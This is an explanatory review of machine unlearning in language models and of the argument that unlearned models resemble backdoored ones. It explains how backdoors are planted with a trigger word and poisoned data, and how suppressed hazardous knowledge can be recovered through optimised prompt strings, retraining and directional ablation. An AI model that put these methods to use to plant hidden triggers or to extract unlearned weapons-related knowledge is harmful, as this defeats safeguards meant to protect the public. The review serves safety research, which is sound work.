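# Unlearning as an added suppression mechanism, and how far unlearned models resemble backdoored models

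## What unlearning and backdoor training change in a language model

Machine unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Much of the early interest in it came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, but a model trained on someone's data contains no single record that a company could delete. With large language models, there are more reasons to use unlearning. Developers may want a model to lose a copyrighted novel, a private person's details, or knowledge that would help someone make a weapon.

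Researchers disagree about what this training does inside the model. Interpretability studies, which examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers, often find that unlearning adds a mechanism that blocks retrieval of knowledge still stored in the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If that is right, an unlearned model has much in common with a backdoored model, which has a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters, so any conclusion about larger models is an extrapolation.

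### The unlearning objective

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal result of unlearning as a model retrained from scratch on everything except the unwanted data. Retraining a large language model for every request is too expensive, and outside auditors seldom have the original data, so the working aim is looser. The model should no longer have memorised the data whose knowledge is to be removed, called the forget set, and it should behave as before on other data, called the retain set.

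Training works by driving down a number called the loss. For unlearning, a common recipe adds two losses together, which Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write in a general form that comes to this:

L = α_f · L_forget + α_r · L_retain

The forget loss is low when the model responds to forget data as the method prescribes, and the retain loss is low when the model still does well on retain data or stays close to a frozen copy of the original. The weights α_f and α_r set the relative importance of the two losses. Methods differ mostly in the forget loss.

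Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method. Ordinary training raises the probability π(y|x) that the model gives to a text y after a prompt x. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the same procedure to lower that probability on the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is meant to roughly undo the earlier training, and uses a simple classifier to show why it tends to go wrong. Each example keeps changing the classifier's weights by about the same amount even after the classifier has stopped predicting the right answer, so the weights keep moving at a steady rate long after the forgetting is done. A language model trained this way soon produces gibberish.

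Gradient difference adds a retain loss to preserve the model's performance on data it should not forget. It minimizes −L(forget set) + L(retain set), where L is here the ordinary training loss. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, found that this helps, but not enough. Some of their models broke down after two passes over the forget set even when the method used retain data. One of them, a Llama-2-7B model trained with a close relative of gradient difference, began a plausible sentence about a fictional author's career and ended it with "running running running".

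Preference methods borrow from the training that teaches chatbots which of two answers people like better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and raises the probability of the first relative to the second, measured against a frozen reference model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose for the collapse, keeps only the rejected answer. Its forget loss, averaged over the forget set, is

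(2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where r = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

Here r is the ratio of the forget text's current probability to its probability in the original model, and β is a positive constant. Differentiating the loss shows that each NPO step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods coincide. As the text becomes improbable, r and the multiplier fall towards 0, so examples that the model has already stopped reproducing eventually have almost no effect on training. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model collapses exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent, and in their experiments NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when the forget set contained half or more of the training data.

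Unlike the methods above, another group trains the model to give a replacement answer, usually some version of "I don't know". In the DPO form, the refusal is the preferred answer and the true answer is the rejected one. Maini and colleagues found DPO unstable and used a simpler variant. They paired each forget question with one of a hundred wordings of "I do not know the answer", then used ordinary training on these pairs and on the retain set. This variant rewards the refusal but has no term that acts directly on the true answer.

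The methods so far all set a target for the model's output. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) sets one for its internal activity. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it to strip models of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. They choose one layer of the model and draw a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed throughout training. The loss is

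L = ||z_f − c·u||² + α · ||z_r − z_ref||²

where z_f is the layer's activity on a token (a word or piece of a word) of forget text, z_r its activity on a token of retain text, and z_ref the activity of the frozen original on that same retain text. The constant c sets how long the target vector is. So the first term drags every forget token towards the same meaningless point, usually a distant one, and the second holds everything else where it was. Li and colleagues found that activity of unusually large size in an early layer is hard for later layers to process, which is why the answer fails to come out. (Later work has traced much of the effect to a single direction in this activity.) They found it enough to adjust the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it. For retain data they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because retain text close to the forget topic risked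 teaching the unwanted knowledge again.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored model must produce this behaviour, called the payload, when the trigger is present and behave normally otherwise.

Suppose someone wants to plant a backdoor in a model that sorts a company's incoming e-mail into complaints and enquiries. They add a few hundred messages to its training data, all containing the nonsense word "brindlewick" and all labelled as enquiries, whatever they are about. The trained model sorts ordinary mail as well as any other model, but it files complaints containing "brindlewick" as enquiries. The nonsense word is the trigger and the misfiling is the payload. Backdoors are hard to find because a tester who doesn't know the trigger will see a model that works well.

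The training data for such a model come in two parts, as they do for unlearning. The poisoned messages teach the model a new response to the trigger, and the clean ones preserve its other behaviour. Dang and colleagues formalise this similarity as a mapping between unlearning and backdoor training. The e-mail model can still recognise a complaint, and would do so if the nonsense word were removed. Backdoor training preserves this ability because the model needs it to handle the clean messages.

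### Where a language model holds a fact

To ask whether unlearning leaves an ability in place in the same way, one needs a rough picture of how a fact gets from the weights to the output. A language model is a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer ℓ as

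X(ℓ+1) = X(ℓ) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

A(ℓ) comes from the attention component, which moves information between token positions. M(ℓ) comes from the feed-forward component, also called the MLP. After the last layer, the model turns the accumulated vector into a probability for each possible next token.

Researchers commonly read the feed-forward component as a memory of keys and values. Its first set of weights holds many key vectors, each of which responds to some pattern in the residual stream. The strengths of those responses are the coefficients, m. A second set of weights holds one value vector for every key, and the output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient:

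M = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

When the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", some keys respond strongly to a stream that contains the Eiffel Tower and a request for a location. Their value vectors, added to the stream, make "Paris" more probable. This description separates what the model has stored from how strongly it retrieves it, but it is simplified. A real model spreads a fact over many vectors in several layers, and attention has to bring the subject and the question together before any key can respond.

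That gives two ways to stop the model from answering "Paris". Training could overwrite the value vectors so that they no longer favour the word, or it could leave them alone and change the upstream computation so that their coefficients stay near zero whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up. The second is suppression, in which the knowledge stays in the weights but doesn't reach the output. Removal means that the weights no longer hold the knowledge, so the model can regain it only by being taught again. The distinction is less clear than this example suggests, because the keys that produce the coefficients are also weights, and if training damages enough of them, there may be little knowledge left to retrieve.

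A model retrained without the data never had the knowledge. Some unlearning methods instead freeze the original weights and train a small add-on module to do the unlearning. These methods can only suppress the knowledge, and Qiu and colleagues note that anyone who can switch the module off may get the old content back. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU alter the original weights, and it is an open question whether they remove the knowledge or only suppress it.

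An unlearning method's design doesn't establish whether it removes knowledge or suppresses it. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) classify methods by intention, with gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, and refusal training and RMU as attempts at suppression. They add that no theory guarantees that gradient ascent removes knowledge, and no direct experimental evidence shows that it does.

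### What a wrong answer shows

Four benchmarks supply most of the behavioural evidence.

- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for hazardous knowledge. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 of them. Guessing scores 25%.
- MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, tests general academic knowledge, again with four options and a chance level of 25%. Unlearning should leave this score where it was.
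- TOFU consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Researchers first teach a model all 200 and then try to make it lose 2, 10 or 20. Answers are free text, so there is no chance level. The standard of comparison is a model that never saw the forget authors.
- FaithUn tests real-world facts that depend on one another, and is meant to show whether unlearning treats connected facts faithfully, as *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes it.

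Unlearning studies usually use WMDP to measure forgetting and MMLU to measure damage. On Zephyr-7B, an open model of 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues report that RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on its cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Results were similar on the larger Yi-34B, where biology accuracy fell from 75.3% to 30.7%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses both benchmarks, testing Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B, again with Wikitext as the retain set.

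A model that knew nothing about dangerous pathogens would score about 25% on the biology questions, and so would a model that had stored all the answers but could not retrieve them. The training loss doesn't distinguish removal from suppression either, because it is computed from outputs or activations, and suppressing a fact can lower it as much as removing the fact.

Better behavioural tests narrow the gap somewhat. Maini and colleagues warn that a model may answer wrongly, or decline to answer, even though the probability it assigns to the true answer hasn't changed. TOFU therefore includes a "truth ratio", which compares the average probability of several false answers with that of a reworded true one. A statistical test then checks whether the unlearned model's ratios could have come from a model that was never trained on the authors to be forgotten. Refusals are especially weak evidence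 of forgetting. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, concludes that if a test checks only whether the answer is missing, a model can pass by refusing to answer while its knowledge is intact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a fact the model no longer recalls directly can often be recovered by reasoning from related facts. Any of these tests can prove that some knowledge remains, but a failure to find it may only mean that nobody has asked the right question.

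To test whether unlearning only hides information, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on models treated with CUT, a forerunner of RMU. These probes are simple classifiers that try to read the correct option from a model's internal activity. They did only slightly better than chance at every layer, and the team concluded that CUT did more than hide the information superficially. That conclusion seems premature. A probe can detect only what the model has retrieved for a given prompt, so a method designed to scramble activity on the text to be forgotten would defeat the probe even if the weights still held the answer.

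### Changing a model's activity to see what it does

Stronger tests, such as activation patching, intervene in the model. Activation patching copies internal activity from one model or run into another to see what information it carries or what it causes. To study unlearning, a researcher gives the original and unlearned models the same question, then replaces part of the unlearned model's activity, such as the coefficients in one group of layers, with the corresponding part from the original. The unlearned model finishes the computation with its own weights. If the old answer comes back, the activity that was replaced had helped suppress it.

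Hong and colleagues used this to separate the storage of a fact from its retrieval. On Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, they restored either the coefficients, the value vectors or the attention output, five consecutive layers at a time. (Value vectors are weights, so restoring those means copying parameters, though the logic is the same.) They scored each repair as

1 − (error after the repair) / (error before it)

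where error is the mean squared difference from the original model's next-token scores. A score near 1 means that the repaired model behaves like the original, and a score near 0 that the repair did nothing. The technique has a weakness that bears on how much such a score proves. Activity copied from the original may bring the answer along with it, and the later the layer, the more likely that becomes, because by then the original has mostly worked out what it is going to say.

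Directional ablation avoids most of that problem. It deletes the component of the residual stream that lies along one chosen direction. If d is a unit vector and x is the stream at some position, the operation replaces x with x − (x·d)d, which leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. A common way to choose d is to average the model's activity over each of two sets of prompts, such as forget questions and harmless ones, and take the difference between the averages. The experimenter then runs the model without that component and checks its answers. A single direction can't encode the answers to hundreds of different questions, so if they return after ablation, they were almost certainly in the unlearned model's weights. If they don't return, the knowledge may be gone, or the suppression may not lie along that direction.

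## Two accounts of unlearning: the knowledge is blocked, or it is partly removed

On the suppression account, unlearning leaves most of the model's stored knowledge in place and adds a mechanism that keeps it out of the output. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that common methods create neurons that inhibit the answer and leave the neurons that encode it intact. On the rival account, unlearning blocks retrieval but also destroys part of the knowledge, and some tests that appeared to recover knowledge actually taught it to the model. The two sides disagree about how much knowledge survives, but neither expects gradient ascent, NPO or RMU to produce the same model as retraining without the data.

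### Why training would favour a block

One argument for suppression is that the forget loss depends only on outputs or activations, so training can lower it as well by withholding a fact as by erasing it. Benchmarks also give developers little reason to prefer erasure. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that most evaluations count a fact as forgotten when the model fails to give the reference answer. This favours methods that block answers over methods that come closer to a model retrained without the forgotten data, because the retrained model may still get some answers partly right from its other knowledge.

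The retain loss then makes erasure the more expensive option. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so features share directions in the internal activity, and an edit aimed at one disturbs others. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, work out the cost for linear edits. Let A be a feature to keep and B a feature to erase, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between their directions. Any linear map that leaves A unchanged and sends B to zero must stretch some vector by a factor of at least

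1 / √(1 − ρ²)

If the directions are perpendicular, the factor is 1 and the edit stretches nothing. The factor is about 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and about 7 when ρ is 0.99, and everything else along the stretched direction grows by the same factor. If A and B point in exactly opposite directions, no such map exists, because deleting B's direction also deletes A. Lowering B's output at the last step avoids the problem and leaves A's output unchanged.

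Unlearning also starts from the original weights and often stops early. Yang and colleagues, for example, end training once the score on the forget set reaches a preset threshold. A small change that blocks the answer can reach that threshold before training has changed much of how the knowledge is stored.

A block would therefore be enough and would need little change to the model, but this doesn't prove that training produces one. The argument also assumes that the model relies on the weights storing the unwanted fact when it processes the retain data. Where it doesn't, the retain loss doesn't protect those weights.

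### A network small enough to trace

Samanta and colleagues examined the question in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input has 16 numbers, each standing for a known feature. A feature is present 10% of the time, with a magnitude between 0.2 and 1, and is otherwise zero. An encoder E squeezes the 16 numbers into 4, and a readout with weights U and biases b turns those back into 16:

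x̂ = ReLU(U·E·x + b)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. In the main experiments the team placed A and B in opposite directions on one axis and kept the encoder fixed. Once the network could reconstruct its inputs, they trained it on the average of

(squared error over all 16 outputs) / 16 + x̂_B²

The second term penalises any output for B. The first term still includes B's reconstruction error, which favours outputting B, but the penalty has 16 times the weight. The total loss is therefore lowest when the model outputs B at 1/17 of the value that reconstruction alone would give. Scaling down the readout achieves this while leaving inputs with B just as distinguishable from inputs without it, so even a perfect solution to this unlearning problem need not lose information. Actual training overshot this solution and pushed B's output almost to zero.

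The bias did much of the work. When B appears alone with magnitude m, the score that enters the ReLU is

z = q·m + b_B

where q measures how strongly B raises its own score. Suppose q is 0.8 and suppression has driven the bias down to −1. Even the largest B, with m = 1, gives z = −0.2, so the output is zero, yet the score still rises with m underneath. If the bias goes back to −0.1, the same input gives 0.7, while an empty input still gives zero. In all 100 models with opposed A and B, q was still positive after suppression.

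Samanta and colleagues measured recovery by AUROC, the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher score than a random input without it, where chance is 0.5. Restoring the one bias raised the average AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. With the detection threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the repaired models detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. In a separate set of 30 such models, AUROC was 0.853 before suppression, 0.504 after it and 0.820 with the bias restored, so restoring the bias reversed about nine-tenths of the drop.

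They also tried replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which raises B's output by turning −0.2 into 0.2 but does not restore detection of B. Because A lowers the score, an input containing only A goes from −1.8 to 1.8 in the example, so the network gives its highest B scores when B is absent. AUROC fell to 0.159. Tests on language models can mislead in the same way, because an intervention that makes forbidden-sounding answers more common has recovered knowledge only if it raises the probability of correct answers more than that of wrong ones.

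Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed encoder preserved B's representation by construction. These results show that a usable signal can remain even when the output shows no sign of it, and that changing one number can expose it. They don't show whether the signal would survive training that could also change the encoder.

### Training the other outputs can weaken the signal

When the encoder trained at the same rate as the readout, the length of B's contribution to the compressed activity fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the compressed activity fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

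The cause counts against a simple version of the training argument. Starting from suppressed models, the team unfroze the encoder and trained only the 15 other outputs, the toy equivalent of a retain loss. B's contribution shrank to 0.0025. When they set B to zero in the training inputs, it stayed at exactly 0.2000, and training on B's own output alone left it at 0.1756. So the retained outputs did nearly all the damage. B occurs independently of the other features, which makes it noise to them in a space they share. Under simplifying assumptions that hold the rest of the network fixed, the retain loss is

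L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) · vᵀHv

Here v is B's contribution, σ² is how much B varies, n is the number of outputs, and H measures how strongly the retained outputs respond. Any part of v that disturbs the retained outputs adds to the loss, so training shrinks that part.

A retain loss can thus protect weights that other knowledge uses and also remove a signal that only interferes with that knowledge. Which effect is larger in a language model probably depends on whether the unwanted fact helps to predict retained text. Facts about a pathogen presumably help with a lot of ordinary biology, whereas B is useless for predicting anything else. Samanta and colleagues note that when features are correlated, training may favor keeping part of the target's contribution.

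Other architectures gave mixed results. With a second trainable layer, suppression lowered AUROC from 0.787 to 0.509. Restoring the bias raised it only to 0.538, and restoring the output weights as well raised it to 0.688. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that doesn't cut off at zero, suppression made the output about twenty times smaller, but the output still separated the two kinds of input, with an AUROC of 0.851.

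The weakened signal was still partly detectable. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, scored 0.718 after training on the other outputs, down from 0.931. Adding noise at 10% of the original activity's size lowered its score to 0.506. Samanta and colleagues say their study doesn't establish that unlearning in language models follows the same dynamics. When they raised an output bias in a tiny transformer, the target's probability rose from 0.0031 to 0.0035, but simple algebra guarantees such a rise, and they don't claim that it shows recovery.

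### Stored concepts that can be read from the weights

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses two-layer networks whose knowledge is visible in their weights. Each network is trained on a logical formula, such as "(a and b and c and d) or (e and f and g and h)", to report whether an input satisfies any bracketed clause. Each clause counts as one concept. Positive neurons detect clauses and raise the network's output, while negative neurons respond to stray variables and lower it.

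The team erased a clause in three ways: gradient ascent, a task vector and distillation. For the task vector, they trained a copy of the network to get better at the clause, then subtracted that change in weights from the original. For distillation, they trained a new network with random starting weights to imitate the old one on data without the clause. They tuned the methods so that the network no longer recognised the target clause but still recognised the others, then retrained the resulting networks on different data.

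The table gives the median number of rounds, out of at most 60, before a network again recognised 80% of the inputs that satisfy the erased clause. Cosine distance compares the weights before and after erasure, where 0 means they point in the same direction and 1 means their directions are unrelated. The clauses share no variables.

| Method | Cosine distance, positive / negative neurons | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on other clauses only |
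|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 / 0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never recovered) |
| Task vector | 0.004 / 0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 1.013 / 0.989 | 17 | never | never |

After gradient ascent or a task vector, the network no longer recognised the clause, but the clause could still be read clearly from its weights. The negative neurons had moved more than the positive ones, which fits strengthened inhibition, though both distances are tiny and cosine distance ignores changes in size. Recovery after training on only the other clauses is hard to explain as relearning, because those data never included the target.

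Kodama and colleagues also tested whether retraining restored the clause by random drift. They split each change in the weights into a part along the line of the original erasure and a part at right angles to it. In task-vector networks retrained on unrelated clauses, the part along that line made up 96% to 100% of the movement on average. Random movement in so few dimensions would give roughly 30% to 40%. For gradient ascent, the share was less consistent, at 77% to 99%.

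These networks are far simpler than language models, and Kodama and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the findings carry over. But they offer a direct view of the storage that language-model studies lack, one that doesn't depend on getting the network to answer.

### Suppression by design

In language models, the closest thing to a known case is one that researchers built. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, present GUARD-IT, a system that never changes the model's weights. In preparation, it groups the forget documents by topic and records the model's average activity on each group at one early layer. When a query arrives, a small separate encoder compares it with the groups. This comparison is the gate. If no similarity reaches 0.55, the model runs as usual. Otherwise GUARD-IT averages the recorded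 activity of the matching groups, strips out the component shared with retain data, and rescales what is left to a vector v. It then replaces the residual stream h with

h′ = (h − αv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖

where α is 0.2 or 0.3 in the Llama experiments. The fraction restores the original length, so only the direction changes.

By the usual measures, GUARD-IT works as well as training. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, near chance, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. It also passed TOFU's statistical test of whether a model resembles one that never saw the authors to be forgotten, where a p-value above 0.05 is a pass. With two authors to forget, Turani and colleagues report p-values of 0.77 on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.92 on one with 3 billion. With ten authors, the smaller model's p-value dropped to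 0.0014, which fails. The two-author passes partly reflect a weaker test, because two authors supply only 40 questions.

Yet the weights are unchanged, and anyone who deletes the stored vectors gets the original model back. This complicates attempts to define removal by behaviour. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that produce a model nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one, and they class inference-time methods as external filters. But their definition allows researchers to compare the unlearned and retrained models by behaviour instead of weights, and by that measure GUARD-IT nearly qualifies in the two-author case.

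Some tests expose the block because it lowers scores further than leaving the text out of training would. On MUSE, a benchmark that uses real news and books, a model retrained without its forget articles still scored 33.1 for knowledge of their content, presumably because it could work out some answers from related material. With GUARD-IT, the score was 0.7. Four of five privacy attacks that try to tell training text from unseen text also fell too far, to an AUROC of about 0.25. Chance is 0.5, so an attacker can reverse the guesses and get about 0.75.

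### Recovery tests that may teach the answer

For ordinary unlearning, where nobody can switch the mechanism off directly, much of the evidence for suppression comes from experiments that bring the knowledge back. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that such experiments can add information to the model as well as draw out what is already there.

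One kind of test searches for a string of tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when it precedes a question. In an earlier study, a string of 100 tokens brought accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. There are just under 1,300 of those questions, with four options each, so specifying the answers to 55% of them takes about

1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits, so in principle it could contain the answers. But the search had used fewer than ten questions, which gave it no obvious source for the answers to the other questions.

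Feng and colleagues tried to inject knowledge into a model through a prompt. They overtrained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the test questions, then used seven of those questions to optimise a string on the copy. When they put this string before every test question, the original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the string may instead have helped the model use what it already knew. Either way, the original model had not been unlearned, so a similar gain in an unlearned model is only weak evidence that the prompt unblocked knowledge.

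Further training has the same problem. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions improved markedly, although it had no knowledge of the authors to recover. They attribute this to spurious correlations in the benchmark. So if an unlearned model does better on the forget authors after training on the others, some of the improvement may be new learning. This doesn't explain every result. Feng and colleagues also cite an RMU model whose accuracy on the biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after training on five retain-set examples.

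Their other main objection is that the results depend on the form of the answer. On the biology questions, an optimised string gave 53.9% accuracy when the test compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3% when the model had to write its answer. Retraining also restored accuracy on the letters much better than on the text of the answers, especially after NPO. In a search for short strings that elicit the correct answer from Zephyr-7B, the ranking of the unlearning methods changed with the answer format. NPO reduced the search's success rate when the model picked a letter, but tended to raise it above the original model's when the model wrote freely. Recovery also took fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data, so a tester who doesn't know how developers unlearned a model may underestimate what remains.

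Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information as possible and cover the ways people will actually use the model. They therefore want researchers to state an "injection budget" that limits how much information a test may supply, and to report leakage in several answer formats. They also recommend tests for memorised text. If a model can still reproduce a forget text from a much shorter prompt, unlearning has failed, but if it can't, the result is inconclusive.

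Their experiments cover few methods and only academic benchmarks. They also argue that current tests may either overstate or understate the success of unlearning. Their argument weakens the evidence for suppression, but it doesn't show that any knowledge has been removed.

### What a new mechanism displaces

A more direct argument for partial removal is that unlearning methods that alter the original weights add no neurons, so they have to build an inhibitor from neurons that already do something else. Most neurons contribute to many pieces of knowledge, so repurposing one will make it worse at some of what it did before. The forget knowledge may be particularly affected, because the neurons easiest to turn into an inhibitor are those that already respond to the forget topic, and these are also likely to help store or retrieve facts about it.

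Unlearned models show collateral damage. Yang and colleagues used six existing methods to unlearn facts about celebrities from the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. Accuracy on the forget set fell to zero with all six, and accuracy on the retain set fell from 89.2% to between 58.4% and 81.7%. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) made small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks and found cases where unlearning had degraded retained knowledge, and others where the supposedly unlearned information was still accessible. But wrong answers on either set don't prove that knowledge was destroyed, because a block that also covered some of the retain set would produce the same scores.

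The distilled networks that Kodama and colleagues built may help explain how displacement works. They failed to learn the missing clause within 60 rounds even when the training data included it, perhaps because the other clauses had taken up the available neurons. But these networks had never learned the clause before, so the result suggests that new knowledge is harder to learn when neurons are already occupied, without showing that reassigning neurons destroys old knowledge.

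### Where the accounts make different predictions

The two accounts differ most clearly on interventions that don't supply the model with answers, such as deleting one direction from the residual stream. If unlearning only blocked the knowledge, removing the block should restore accuracy to its original level. If unlearning also removed some of the knowledge, accuracy should recover only partly, as it does when ablation is applied to RMU. Partial recovery isn't conclusive, because a second mechanism may still be blocking the knowledge.

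Tests that do add information need a control model that never had the knowledge. Both models get the same optimised string or the same retraining. If the knowledge was only suppressed, the unlearned model should improve faster and further than the control, and the difference between them estimates how much knowledge had survived. If the knowledge was completely removed, the two models should improve equally. Phi-1.5 serves as the control for TOFU, and the distilled networks serve as the control for the logical clauses. A control is harder to find for real-world facts, since few models of similar quality will have missed them in training.

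The pattern of recovery across facts matters as well as the average. If a single mechanism blocks a whole topic, removing it should restore the topic's facts together, including those absent from the retraining data. If unlearning destroyed some of the knowledge, recovery would probably be patchier. When some facts fail to return under ablation, retraining and every answer format, while related facts return each time, the missing facts were more likely damaged than blocked.

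The two accounts also explain errors on the retain set differently. If an overly broad block caused them, lifting the block should correct them along with the errors on the forget set. If training reassigned the neurons involved, the model could recover the forget-set answers and still make the retain-set errors.

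## The argument that an unlearned model is a kind of backdoored model

If unlearning adds a gate that blocks answers depending on the input, the unlearned model resembles a backdoored one. The backdoor would be unusual because its trigger makes the model fail at something it could previously do. "Inverted trigger" is a natural name for this, but it fits two different mechanisms.

An unlearned model could resemble a backdoored model in two ways. In the first, the ability works unless forget-set content appears in the input, so that content is the trigger and failure is the payload. In the second, the ability is off by default, and only a key, such as a password in the prompt, turns it on. The model fails a plain forget-set question in both cases. If the question is disguised well enough to avoid the trigger, the model answers it in the first case but still fails in the second without the key.

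### Forgetting written as backdoor training

Dang and colleagues formalise the off-switch version. In ordinary backdoor training, an attacker uses a trigger function T to insert the trigger into an input and a relabelling function Ω to replace the correct output with the payload. For the e-mail model in the earlier example, T adds "brindlewick" to a complaint and Ω changes its label to "enquiry".

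Dang and colleagues apply this scheme to a model's internal activity. Let z_f be the activity of the model in training on a piece of forget text, and let z_f,ref be the activity of the frozen original on the same text. Training that aimed to preserve the model would give z_f the target z_f,ref. Unlearning uses the altered pair

(T(z_f), Ω(z_f,ref)), where T(z_f) = z_f and, for RMU, Ω(z_f,ref) = c·u

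So T is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Nobody has to insert a trigger, because the forget text already contains one. Ω throws away the original activity and substitutes RMU's random target. The full loss, averaged over both sets, is

L = α_f · ℓ(f(T(z_f)), Ω(z_f,ref)) + α_r · ℓ(f(z_r), z_r,ref)

where f is the network and ℓ measures how far its result lies from the target. Perfect training would give

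f(z_r) = z_r,ref and f(z_f) = Ω(z_f,ref)

Retain text would then produce the same activity as before, and forget text would produce the random target. If ℓ is squared distance, this is the RMU loss in different notation.

In their most substantive claim, Dang and colleagues argue that a forget-set word in a harmless question acts like a trigger in clean text. It pulls the model's activations towards the random target, and the model gives a wrong or meaningless answer. The equations don't cover such mixed inputs, because every training text belongs wholly to the forget set or the retain set. But there is a reason to expect the effect, because RMU applies its forget loss to every token of a forget text, including words like "the", which also occur in retain text with the opposite target. Such words don't distinguish the two sets, so a term like "SARS-CoV-2", which is frequent in the biology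 forget set and presumably rare in the retain set's Wikipedia articles, is a much more reliable cue. In their own tests, accuracy on harmless questions fell under all nine unlearning methods when one wrong option contained that term, as the argument predicts.

The formalism fits gradient ascent and NPO less well. These methods only push down the probability of a text, so there is no target for Ω to return. To connect them with RMU, Dang and colleagues imagine adding a small random vector to the activity on a forget text. If the vector averages to zero and has variance μ in every direction, a second-order approximation gives

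average loss with the vector ≈ loss without it + (μ/2) · Tr(H)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activity, and its trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures in each direction. If the loss curves upwards, the trace is positive and the random vector makes the forget text less probable. NPO is designed to do the same, so they conclude that NPO and its relatives in effect add noise to the activity on forget text.

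The derivation shows that noise raises the loss, but not that a higher loss implies noise, since many other changes to a network also raise it. It also assumes a small noise vector that averages to zero, while RMU's target is a fixed point, usually a distant one, with no negative coordinates. Dang and colleagues add an empirical check, and their accuracy results for NPO don't depend on the derivation. For methods that work on the output, though, the formalism is better read as an analogy.

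Dang and colleagues also describe the retain loss as a defence against the backdoor, since it holds harmless text at its original activity. That label is debatable, because attackers use clean data too, partly to teach the model that only the trigger should set off the payload. The retain loss has the same role in unlearning. Without it, little in training would make the model treat forget text differently from any other text, so the retain loss helps to confine the suppression to forget text as well as limiting the damage. How narrowly the suppression is confined presumably depends on whether the retain set contains enough forget-set words in harmless contexts. Dang and colleagues tried to make up for the absence of such examples by adding random noise to the retain targets, which recovered some of the lost accuracy.

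### What the word "backdoor" adds

Since T changes nothing, it can be dropped from the loss. The loss then trains the model to produce a new behaviour on one class of inputs and to keep its existing behaviour on the rest. Refusal training does the same, with harmful requests as the class and refusal as the new behaviour, and so does teaching a model to answer French questions in French. If fitting these equations were enough to make a model backdoored, almost any targeted fine-tuning would produce a backdoor.

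In an ordinary backdoor, T creates two versions of the same input, one with the trigger and one without, so a tester can delete "brindlewick" from a complaint and confirm that the ability is intact. Unlearning offers no such comparison, because removing the forget-set content from a forget-set question may leave no question to ask. The loss also doesn't favour a blocked answer over a destroyed one, since both can satisfy f(z_f) = Ω(z_f,ref).

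Dang and colleagues conclude that current methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it. The formalism is compatible with this conclusion but doesn't imply it. The evidence has to come from experiments that recover the knowledge or trace what blocks it inside the network.

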